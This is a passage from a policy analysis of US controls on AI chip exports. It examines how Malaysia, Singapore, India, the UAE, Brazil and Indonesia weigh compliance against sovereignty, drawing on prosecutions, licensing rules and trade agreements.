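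Washington may not have a complete list either. BIS has no licence applications to consult for most sales to Malaysian companies before 19 November 2026. Many servers also go directly from factories in Asia to Malaysia without passing through American customs. Nvidia knows its own customers, but other companies build and resell many of the servers that contain its chips. The November 2026 rule should give BIS better information on new purchases. American law generally keeps licensing information confidential, although the government can release it if it decides this is in the national interest.

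Malaysia is partly responsible for how little it knows about the AI chips in the country. The United States had asked it to monitor incoming chips in March 2025, and it could have required importers to register them that July. Its investment agency, which approves data-centre projects, could have asked each applicant how many chips it planned to install, as Johari proposed in November 2026. Collecting this information earlier would have added paperwork for investors Malaysia was trying to attract, and might have produced an official figure for how much of the industry depended on Chinese customers. There is no evidence that ministers avoided keeping records for that reason, but not having them was convenient while the boom lasted.

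BIS has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, and without these records Malaysia cannot easily prove that it is not one of them. Its request for a list showed willingness but required little of Malaysia, since the United States had to act next. A law that made operators report their chips and allowed inspectors to count them would be a stronger sign.

Even that law, as Johari described it, would not necessarily reveal who was using the chips. To find out, Malaysia would have to make data centres identify their tenants and the tenants' owners. Malaysia would then hold a record of Chinese companies' use of American chips that Washington could ask to see, and each request would force it to choose between the United States and China, its two largest investors.

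## Whether compliance and membership are rewarded: Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore had done more than Malaysia to satisfy Washington. It signed the Pax Silica declaration at the launch in December 2025, when its prosecutors had already been pursuing suspected chip fraud for more than nine months. BIS still put both countries under the same licence requirement in November 2026. India signed two months after Singapore and was not put under the requirement. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed in January 2026, and in July its government and two local companies became eligible to receive chips without a licence. Other governments can use these cases to estimate p_c, the probability that a state which complies with American conditions gets the chips.

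### Why Singapore charges fraud rather than smuggling

Singapore enforces UN sanctions and controls the goods listed by the main multilateral export-control groups. It does not enforce controls that one country imposes alone, such as the American rules on AI chips. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) repeats this policy and adds that companies in Singapore should take foreign controls into account, and that the government does not condone fraud to evade them.

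The policy limits what prosecutors can charge. A trader who ships an Nvidia server from Singapore to Shenzhen may break American law without breaking Singaporean law. But if the trader told the manufacturer that the server was going to a data centre in Malaysia, the lie is fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that someone deceived the seller, and do not need to show that anyone broke a foreign export rule.

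Singapore charged three men on 27 February 2025, a day after police and customs officers searched 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors accuse two Singaporeans of deceiving server suppliers in 2024 about who would receive the equipment, and a Chinese national of making a similar false claim in 2023. They put the transactions at about $390 million. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the servers came from the American companies Dell and Supermicro and had gone on to Malaysia. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies with such offences, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs, which did not report any convictions.

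Malaysia had seized servers but announced no prosecutions under its permit directive, so Singapore had the stronger enforcement record. Singapore's government insists that no foreign government asked it to investigate. That lets it tell Beijing that it is punishing lies to suppliers rather than sales to China.

This approach does not cover every case. Renting chips to a Chinese customer involves no false declaration unless the operator promised its supplier not to. A smuggler with an accomplice inside the supplier may not have deceived the supplier. American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Supermicro helped route servers to China. If they are right, a defendant in Singapore could argue that the supplier knew where the goods were going.

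### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known suspect is the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that the company channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

The United States and Singapore began investigating the company separately. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the timeline of the American investigation, and the Ministry of Home Affairs is the source for the Singaporean timeline.

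| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible diversion | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open their own investigation |
| May–June 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records; Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS agents visit the company on 24 June | Police interview Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, on the day of the visit and impound her passport |
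| From July 2025 | Justice Department leads the criminal investigation | Police repeatedly ask for American help in getting information from Supermicro |
| February 2026 | | Police find too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations, warn her for giving them inaccurate information, and bar her from returning |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed and six related companies | Investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues |

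Singapore says it learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only when the BIS agents arrived. Its police suspected that servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared. Most of the evidence was abroad, in the seller's US records and in records of what happened to the servers after they reached Malaysia. The ministry complained that Supermicro cooperated little and that the US Justice Department and the FBI provided limited help despite repeated requests. Malaysia had no register of imported chips, which also made Singapore's case harder to prove.

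The Americans may have withheld information simply because prosecutors were preparing arrests. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder and two others for allegedly sending about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a South-east Asian front company. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, notes that American prosecutors have not charged Nvidia or Supermicro. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for not providing information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

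The FBI asked Indonesia to help trace Megaspeed's chips. Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided the company's local subsidiary and found unused server racks without the processors, which suggests that the chips were never installed there. Being a founding member of Pax Silica did not give Singapore's police priority. By Singapore's account, it waited more than a year for American help while American investigators worked with Indonesia, which is outside the coalition.

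An American official could also find fault with Singapore's handling of the case. The police held Huang's passport for eight months and then let her leave, and the other six people under investigation have been outside Singapore since the inquiry began. In November 2026, reports of an affair between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, turned the case into a scandal in Washington. American intelligence officials suspect she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had been thorough and had no basis for prosecuting her further.

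### Singapore's response to its listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, and listed Singapore among the countries that it says have an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Teo had been in Washington on 12 and 13 November and had discussed Megaspeed with the deputy secretary of state. Any private assurances the administration may have given her there did not keep Singapore off the list.

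The government replied without protest. In a joint statement on 17 November, the digital and trade ministries said they were talking to affected companies and American officials and exploring how to facilitate "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The same day, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce. CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to work out practical arrangements for users in Singapore. Asked about relations with Washington, Teo said it was useful to look at the whole relationship, not just one part of it, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026).

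Singapore's prime minister then went further and was ready to help American officials check how companies were using the chips, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). On 24 November he said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). This keeps the legal principle but makes a practical concession, since American officials would verify the use of chips on Singaporean soil. He also repeated the complaint that Singapore had asked for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming".

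He had a good explanation for much of the traffic. Most chips recorded as sales to Singapore are shipped to other countries. Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to customers billed in Singapore, but sent less than 2% of its shipments there. Many international companies buy through Singapore, so an invoice may have a Singaporean address when the server goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre elsewhere. The gap between billing and shipments does not show that anyone diverted those chips, but it explains why BIS would worry about Singapore and why Singapore's officials cannot easily say where all the chips went.

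American officials gave mixed signals in return. At a briefing on 1 December, Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica at the State Department, praised Singapore's cooperation and said that "trustworthy entities" would keep getting American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) also reports his remarks and notes that Washington had just listed Singapore as a diversion risk. Helberg could not promise any licences, because the Commerce Department issues them. On 20 November, President Trump had gone much further than the rule, saying "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and threatening "tremendous penalties". EconoTimes adds that he gave no details and had not briefed his officials.

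In early December, Singapore had received praise and was still in talks, but no exemption for the country had been published and no licence for a Singaporean company had been announced. On 27 November, the deputy prime minister could not confirm whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Singapore. The exemption for American-owned buyers gives the country some protection, since Teo says there are about 6,000 American companies there, but it does not cover locally owned data-centre companies.

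### India's route into Pax Silica

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put India in its middle tier, with the same ceiling on chips as Vietnam. Washington launched Pax Silica without India that December, and Indian commentators worried that the country had missed a chance to help shape semiconductor supply chains. In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would be invited. India signed on 20 February, the last day of an international AI summit in New Delhi.

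Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, argues that Pax Silica was always more about AI than about chip-making, in which India is weak. The declaration uses "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once. India is a huge market for AI services, and Washington wanted it to adopt American technology before Chinese or Indian products became established. This explains the American interest better than India's modest place in the chip industry does.

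India also had reasons to join Pax Silica that went beyond chips and didn't depend on an export licence. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, Indian carmakers and electronics firms ran into shortages, according to *India Joins Pax Silica* in the magazine India's World. Pax Silica covers minerals, so it offered India help with this problem. The magazine also expected membership to bring investment, joint research and a say in standards for AI and trusted infrastructure.

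#### Tariffs and chips

India signed the declaration while it was settling a trade dispute with the United States. The United States had raised its tariff on most Indian goods to 50% in August 2025, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. Early in February 2026, the two governments announced a framework for an interim trade deal that would cut the rate to 18%. India signed the declaration about two weeks later, so the lower tariff could look like a reward for joining.

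Better relations may have made both agreements possible, a simpler explanation that also fits the timing. Tariffs on Indian goods are separate from the BIS rules on which chips Indians may buy. In the trade framework, the two governments said they would expand trade in graphics processors and other data-centre goods, but they did not change the licensing rules. An Indian-owned company needed no licence for advanced chips before the deal or the signature, and it still needed none in early December.

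Bhandari sees one useful connection in the trade deal, which commits both governments to setting rules of origin that determine which country a product counts as coming from. He thinks the deal's wording on this is stricter than in other American deals. Such rules make it harder to pass off Chinese goods as Indian, which may help India's reputation as a trustworthy partner, but they do not apply to chips inside Indian data centres.

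#### The worry about autonomy

Critics of India's decision fear that the coalition will later impose export controls or technology-sharing rules that limit India's dealings with countries outside it. India's World calls this the deeper structural concern, and it is a reasonable one, since India has spent decades keeping ties with several powers and belongs to BRICS. The magazine describes India as the first member without an American alliance treaty, but neither Singapore nor the UAE has a mutual-defence treaty with the United States. It also warns that India could replace one dependence with another if it ends up confined to packaging and assembling chips.

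The current declaration is non-binding, so it justifies little of this fear. India's record also suggests that it would resist being told whom to exclude. Bhandari expects that if India barred Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did when it kept Huawei out of its telecoms networks. He expects India to guard equally against crippling dependence on the United States, and advises Washington to assure India that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology the country has adopted.

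#### Public computing on American chips

India has more reason than most to want that assurance, because its government subsidises access to AI chips. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, pays part of the cost when researchers, start-ups and public bodies rent chips from private cloud companies it has selected. By early 2026 it offered about 38,000 chips at an average of 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, and the government had announced another 20,000.

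The 2025 ceiling would have constrained a programme of this size. It allowed the whole country about 49,900 H100s over three years under ordinary licences, and 58,000 chips of that power would have exceeded it even without any private purchases. The comparison is rough, since some of the programme's chips are weaker than an H100, some are stronger, and some arrived before 2025. Indian companies could also have used the Diffusion Rule's other routes. But India clearly gained when the United States abandoned the rule in May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica existed.

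The programme makes computing power cheaper, but Bhandari points out that it relies on American technology, namely Nvidia's Blackwell processors and Google's own AI chips. As more Indian researchers come to depend on it, an interruption in American supply would do more damage.

### What the UAE gave and received

The UAE is the clearest example of a state being rewarded for compliance. G42, its leading AI company, once used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023, under American pressure, its chief executive said it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and its investment arm sold its Chinese holdings soon after. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, backed by an agreement on security assurances that the companies had worked out with both governments. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation that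 included plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

The legal benefits came in a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in print on 14 July, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that BIS treats with suspicion and into A:5, the group of close partners that includes India. It also set out who in the UAE may receive advanced chips without a licence:

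- government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. No company in Singapore or Malaysia has a published route like this.

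The approval has limits even for G42. It expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after it took effect, unless BIS announces otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. BIS did not explain in the rule what that would involve. Nine months is also much shorter than the years it takes to build and pay for a data centre. The approval also does not override controls based on how, or for whom, a company uses the chips. Morrison Foerster places the November 2026 limit on serving Chinese customers among these controls, so G42 appears to need a licence, like any other operator, before it rents a large cluster to a Chinese firm.

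#### Why other states cannot easily copy it

BIS credited the UAE with effective export controls and said that an American export-control officer stationed there works closely with local authorities. But the Federal Register notice also cites decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's help in a recent American military operation, and Emirati investment in the United States that BIS values at more than $1 trillion, well above Singapore's annual economic output. The notice mentions the 2025 framework on AI but not Pax Silica. The UAE had agreed to that framework, and made its main concessions on Chinese technology, before Pax Silica existed.

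The UAE also did not have to align with the United States more broadly. It joined BRICS in 2024, and Huawei equipment remained in its telecoms networks while G42 was removing its own Huawei equipment. Bhandari cites American concern that the UAE increasingly works with China on AI. The largest concessions came from G42, a single company that needed the chips, whereas a government-wide break with China would have hurt many businesses that had no use for the chips.

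The UAE's experience shows other hedging states that Washington will reward specific, verifiable concessions, at least from a rich and militarily useful partner. It gives little guidance on what the same concessions would earn a state without the UAE's money or military bases. Indonesia, for example, could make its largest data-centre company remove every Huawei switch, but it could not also offer a trillion dollars of investment.

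### The withdrawal of AI models in June 2026

Foreign users can also lose access to the AI models that run on these chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. Access returned on 1 July, a little under three weeks later.

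The department acted out of concern about what the models could do in cyberattacks, not because of anything users had done. Customers who had followed every rule also lost access, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is a privilege the producing state can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access.

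Chip buyers have more protection than these users did, because a chip keeps working after the supplier stops selling, while a rented model stops working as soon as the company switches it off. This gives governments a reason to want chips in their own country, preferably under local ownership. It also weakens the American case for relying on hosted services instead, because the June directive interrupted that kind of service.

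The episode does not show that Washington treats partners badly. The interruption was short, and the department authorised release to some trusted partners that same month. A good relationship may therefore have helped a few users, though they could not have known beforehand that it would. In March, Bhandari had advised Washington to promise that it would not withdraw technology arbitrarily. That danger was still hypothetical then, but by July every foreign ministry had an example of it.

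### Whether membership buys secure supply

If coalition membership protected a state's chip supply, signatories should face lighter licensing than similar non-members. The table shows licensing treatment in early December 2026 for buyers that are neither American- nor Chinese-owned.

| State | Pax Silica | Action on chip security | Licence needed for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Signed December 2025 | Fraud prosecutions; offer to facilitate American checks | Yes |
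| Malaysia | Not a signatory | Export permit and seizures | Yes |
| India | Signed February 2026 | No prominent measures aimed at AI chips | No |
| UAE | Signed January 2026 | Assurances to Washington; G42 removed Chinese equipment | Yes, except for the government and listed companies |

Neither signing nor enforcement predicts the outcomes in the last column. Singapore signed and got the same licence requirement as Malaysia. India needs no licence, but it needed none before it signed. Only the UAE's position improved after it joined, and BIS gave other reasons for that. Four states are too few to rule out a smaller benefit. Membership may have helped Teo get a meeting with Kessler the day after BIS released the rule, though a quick meeting does not secure a supply of chips. It may also make BIS slower to add India to the list.

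#### Diversion rather than disloyalty

A defender of the rule would reply that BIS listed Singapore because chips might reach China through it, not because it was disloyal. Even a reliable partner can become such a route if companies send enough trade through it. On this view, licensing lets BIS tell honest Singaporean buyers from front companies, and the honest ones will get their chips after some delay. BIS would have been careless to exempt Singapore for signing a declaration when the best-known suspect had its headquarters there.

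Much of this is persuasive, and it implies that membership has little effect on p_c, which depends on whether BIS expects chips sent to a country to stay where they should. If so, a government that wants American chips should put its effort into inspections and records rather than joining coalitions. But it controls only part of the risk. Singapore cannot inspect servers that never enter the country, and it says it could not obtain the evidence it needed from the United States.

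But BIS has not treated similar risks consistently. It describes the UAE as a major logistics hub with transport links that smugglers might exploit, and it praises the UAE for letting an American officer work there. BIS has long kept such an officer in Singapore too, and its agents inspected Megaspeed there in June 2025. In India's case, Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that a local drug company had shipped about $300 million of servers with restricted chips to Russia. BIS may see good reasons to treat the countries differently, such as the number of Chinese customers in each, but it has not published a standard that a government could meet to get off the list.

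#### What this does to the compliance inequality

Before 19 November 2026, a Singaporean-owned company needed no licence, whether or not Singapore prosecuted anyone. The chances of access with and without compliance, p_c and p_n, were both close to one, so enforcement did almost nothing to improve Singapore's access to chips. Singapore's interest in its reputation as a place to do business better explains the prosecutions. The listing lowered both probabilities. If BIS now approves applications from careful countries more readily, it will have created a new reward for compliance.

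Suppose instead that there is a probability r of Washington cutting off access for reasons that have nothing to do with the recipient government's conduct, as it did with the models in June. The chances of access become (1 − r)p_c and (1 − r)p_n, so a government should comply only if:

(1 − r)(p_c − p_n)(V − W) > K

In the earlier example, with a reliable promise and a firm threat, complying brought an expected gain of 48 against a burden of 30. If r is 20%, the gain falls to 38.4 and the government still complies, but it stops complying if r is above 37.5%. Even at 20%, a complying government's chance of having to fall back on its alternative rises from 10% to 28%, so it gains nearly three times as much from improving that alternative. It may therefore keep complying while it looks harder for other suppliers.

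Singapore's first response fits that pattern at least in part, since it offered more cooperation after BIS listed it. Three weeks is too short to tell whether it will also look for other suppliers. The licence decisions will be more informative. If Singaporean companies get approvals in weeks while Malaysian ones wait for months, other governments will have a reason to copy Singapore's enforcement. BIS could make the reward clearer by publishing a list of approved Singaporean companies with a 30-day deadline for new applicants, as it did for the UAE.

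## Sovereignty objections and the case of Brazil

Even if a Singaporean data-centre company gets its chips within weeks, its government may still resent having to ask Washington. Ministers, legislators and commentators in hedging states object to conditions on chips for reasons that a quick licence would not remove. These objections are part of K, the burden of complying in the compliance inequality, and they can make K much larger than the administrative cost of screening. People tend to group them under "sovereignty", but they are at least four separate arguments, and a policy change that addressed one might not address the others.

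### Four objections

| Objection | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Only the host state may decide whom a business on its territory serves. BIS decides this for data centres that use American chips. | BIS exercises a power that belongs to the host state. |
| Equality | No state should rank other sovereign states without their consent. The United States has ranked them for access to chips. | The ranking wrongs the states it disadvantages. |
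| Dependence | A country that builds its AI industry on American chips cannot quickly replace them. A government that controls an essential supply can use it as pressure in other disputes. | Accepting the chips exposes the country to pressure on matters unrelated to AI. |
| Non-alignment | The state has undertaken not to act for one great power against another. The conditions make its companies refuse some customers because they are Chinese. | Accepting the conditions breaks the undertaking. |

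Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) appealed to the principle behind the jurisdiction objection when it defended a 2025 trade agreement with the United States. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) promises that one disputed clause will operate under "Malaysian law, not U.S. law". The November 2026 rule contains no such assurance and covers sales between two Malaysian companies. Its limit on serving Chinese customers applies even when a foreign manufacturer has built the American chip into its own product. American export law normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that suppliers cannot use this exemption if they know of a prohibited use.

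BIS will also learn a good deal about computing inside the five listed countries, because the monthly reports on sales to American-owned companies must identify the equipment, its processing capacity, the quantities and the parties involved (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister has been asking Washington for this kind of information about his own country.

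The equality objection is too strong as the table states it. States are equal in legal status, but every exporter trusts some foreign governments more than others, and no state has a right to another's chips. A more modest and defensible version is that a supplier that ranks states should publish its standard and apply it evenly. BIS called Brazil a higher-than-normal risk, but Queiroz points out that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of diversion specific to Brazil. Government agencies in the UAE can receive advanced chips without a licence, while Brazilian ones cannot. Two European commissioners publicly raised a similar concern in January 2025, when the Diffusion Rule put some EU members in the top tier and others in the middle one.

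Tengku Zafrul Aziz came close to stating the dependence objection when, as Malaysia's trade minister, he defended the trade agreement with the United States to lawmakers. He spoke of "the geopolitical reality we face" in dealing with the world's largest economic power and Malaysia's biggest trading partner, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. In November 2026, President Trump announced that he had told the Philippines, which had joined Pax Silica in April, to buy all its farm products from American farmers from 1 January. He asked whether Brazil, one of its current suppliers, would help the Philippines in a dispute with China. Trump cited American support for the country rather than chips, but he was using one kind of dependence to win a concession on something unrelated, as the objection predicts.

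The non-alignment objection matters most to governments that have publicly committed to neutrality. In its document, MITI asks whether the trade agreement would "undermine our neutrality policy" and answers that it would not. Anwar Ibrahim took the same position a year later, when he promised to enforce export laws but refused to keep Chinese investors out. The limit on remote access is hard to reconcile with neutrality because it depends on where customers or their parent companies are headquartered. Malaysia could more easily accept a limit on military users of any nationality, but this would be less useful to Washington, which also wants to slow China's commercial AI developers.

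The two main requirements of the November 2026 rule raise different objections. The limit on serving Chinese customers raises the non-alignment objection, because it makes data centres act against Chinese companies. It applies equally in Johor and Frankfurt, so it does not rank host states. The licence requirement for five named countries raises the equality objection because it ranks states, but it applies even to a hospital in São Paulo that has no Chinese customers, so it does not in itself make anyone act against China. BIS could therefore satisfy the equality objection by removing Brazil from the list, and the non-alignment objection would be as strong as before.

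### Three replies

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as a way to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Defenders of the rule can answer that if the United States may refuse to sell a sensitive product, it may presumably sell it on conditions. This is a good reply to the equality objection, since sellers do not generally have to treat all buyers alike.

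The argument that buyers consent to American conditions is weaker as a reply to the jurisdiction objection. Nvidia sells the chips and sets its own contract terms, while BIS adds conditions as a regulator. A Malaysian company that bought its chips in 2025 never agreed to the limit on Chinese tenants that now binds it. BIS could respond that buyers have long known that American law applies to chips abroad and that its rules change, but knowing that rules may change is not the same as agreeing to every later change.

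Another reply is that acceptance is voluntary. Whether that is true depends on the starting point. If nobody outside the United States is entitled to American chips, a conditional sale only adds an option. But on 18 November 2026, a Brazilian-owned company did not need a licence merely because it was in Brazil. Compared with that position, the rule took away access and offered part of it back on conditions. Both starting points are defensible, so one side can honestly describe the rule as an offer and the other as a threat.

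A country's acceptance is also more voluntary early on. If it has no AI data centres, it can turn the terms down and lose only its plans. Once its banks have lent billions and its ministries run their services on American chips, refusing would hurt it much more. The dependence objection is about this later stage, so the fact that the first purchase was voluntary does not answer it.

#### Enacting the same rule at home

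One reply is that a state can enact the condition itself. If Brazil's Congress passed a law requiring data centres to get permission before renting large clusters to foreign companies, Brazilian officials would decide whether to grant it, Brazilian courts could review those decisions, and Congress could repeal the law. This would seem to remove the jurisdiction objection completely.

But if the Brazilian authority approved a Chinese tenant that BIS would refuse, the operator would still need an American licence and could lose its supply of chips by going ahead without one. Brazil would therefore gain only the power to refuse tenants that BIS would allow.

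Domestic law can therefore resolve the sovereignty objection or merely hide it, depending on what the law leaves the host state to decide. Singapore prosecutes traders who lie to their suppliers, which is an offence under Singaporean law regardless of what BIS permits. Malaysia's permit comes closer to hiding the objection, because Malaysian officials have nothing left to decide once BIS has refused a re-export licence.

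A state can genuinely adopt rules that another power wrote. Norway writes most EU market rules into its own law despite having no vote on them, which Norwegian critics complain about. But Norway receives market access under a treaty, and an independent court hears disputes about it. A state that copies American chip rules has neither protection unless it negotiates a treaty that provides one. Malaysia and Indonesia both signed treaties that deal with export controls.

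### Malaysia's trade agreement

Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its full text is in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). The table compares the agreement's most disputed clauses with MITI's explanation of them.

| Article | What Malaysia accepted | MITI's explanation |
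|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | When Washington notifies it of an import restriction on a third country, adopt one "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timeline, to address a shared concern | Discussion comes first; Malaysia acts only if its own interests are involved |
| 5.2 | "Align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and keep its companies from undermining them | The two countries "will cooperate" on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law |
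| 5.3 | The United States may end the agreement and restore higher tariffs if Malaysia signs a trade deal that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail | Washington gets no veto, and termination is a last resort |

Article 5.2 is the provision relevant to chips. MITI's summary omits its most demanding part, the commitment to align with unilateral controls. It is unclear whether "in force" meant the controls that existed on the day of signature or any that Washington might adopt later. On the second reading, Malaysia would have committed to aligning with the November 2026 rule a year before anyone had seen it. Malaysia would pass the law "through its domestic regulatory process", but the United States would supply the content. This arrangement matches the third reply almost word for word.

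Malaysia also agreed to cooperate on restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List, and to explore a system for reviewing foreign investment. In return, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own export controls. That sentence would not have entitled Malaysia to any licences even if it had complied fully, because it uses "may" rather than the "shall" used for Malaysia's main duties.

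The agreement also provides no neutral judge. If either government thinks the other has broken it, that government may act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Both can still impose new tariffs for security or several other reasons. These terms apply to both countries, but Malaysia depends far more on the American market than the United States does on Malaysia's.

Domestic critics called the deal an "act of surrender". RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) reports complaints that the government had rushed it, that its terms were asymmetrical, and that Article 5.3 was a "poison pill" aimed at deals with countries such as China. The last complaint was slightly overstated. The article covers new bilateral trade or preferential economic agreements, so leasing a data centre to a Chinese company would not trigger it, and MITI said that existing agreements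 such as ASEAN's were safe.

The ministry's strongest argument was that Malaysia would face higher tariffs without the agreement, including separate ones that threatened RM56.2 billion of semiconductor exports to the United States. Zafrul told lawmakers that the wider text contained "guardrails" for national interests. But before leaving office he too acknowledged that the arrangement was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*.

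#### From "null and void" to a new negotiation

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's worldwide tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia had agreed to the deal largely to limit those tariffs. On 15 March the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void". CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* reports that the government retreated from this statement the next day and confirmed it the day after. "It is not on hold. It is no longer there," Johari said, according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026).

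The agreement was to take effect 60 days after both governments certified that they had completed their legal procedures, or on another date they chose. Malaysia never ratified the agreement, so the export-control clause did not bind the country. RANE found in March that neither side had given formal written notice of termination.

Malaysia's trade with the United States grew by 10.1% in the first four months of 2026, which gave ministers little reason to hurry (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). But Washington was preparing new tariffs under other laws, and by July Johari had promised to assess the agreement and consult members of parliament before a decision on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). The agreement is not void in any ordinary sense, because ministers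 may still ratify it.

In late November, Malaysia was among 14 economies facing proposed tariffs under the Trade Act of 1974. *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that Malaysia wanted its total tariff capped at 19%, the rate it had obtained in 2025. Malaysia already faced a 10% tariff connected with forced labour, and a proposed 18% tariff for excess production capacity would bring the total to 28%, Johari said on 1 December (*US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%*, The Star, 2026).

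The government's enthusiasm for the treaty fell when the tariff threat disappeared and partly recovered when the threat came back. If the sovereignty objection had been decisive, ministers would have had no reason to reopen a question they had declared closed. The objection did make ratification politically difficult and gave Johari a popular reason to walk away, but the tariff threat better explains when the government's position changed.

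Malaysia introduced its chip permit much more quietly. MITI issued it by directive three months before the treaty, without asking parliament to approve a foreign obligation. The treaty also gave critics much more to object to. The permit covered chips leaving Malaysia, while the treaty covered every unilateral American export control, as well as labour, digital taxes, cheese names and nuclear fuel. The contrast therefore does not show that hedging states accept a condition in their own law but reject the same condition in a treaty.

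### Indonesia's trade agreement

Indonesia signed its own reciprocal trade agreement with the United States in February 2026. In the preamble, as given in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026), the two countries look forward to "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters", a phrase also used in the Malaysian agreement. Energy Connects' *Trump, Prabowo Finish Trade Deal Slashing Tariff Rate to 19%* reports that Indonesia agreed to align with American export controls and sanctions on sensitive technologies, restrict dealings with blacklisted entities, and stop its companies from helping others get round the controls. As with Malaysia, Washington may end the deal and restore higher tariffs if Indonesia signs a new bilateral trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests.

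Indonesian negotiators got some security provisions removed. According to the economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, the United States agreed to drop articles on nuclear reactors, the South China Sea, and defence and border security. This allowed the government to call the agreement "purely related to trade" in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Hartarto also said the agreement respected each country's sovereignty.

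That defence works only if export controls count as trade policy. They regulate trade, but their purpose is national security. The White House's *Trump Administration Finalizes Trade Deal with Indonesia* (2026) lists "adequate export controls and investment security" among the areas in which the two countries will cooperate. Indonesia removed the articles that would have been most visible to its public and to Beijing and kept one that could affect more companies. This is a sensible choice for a hedging government, because a clause on blacklisted entities attracts less attention than one on the South China Sea.

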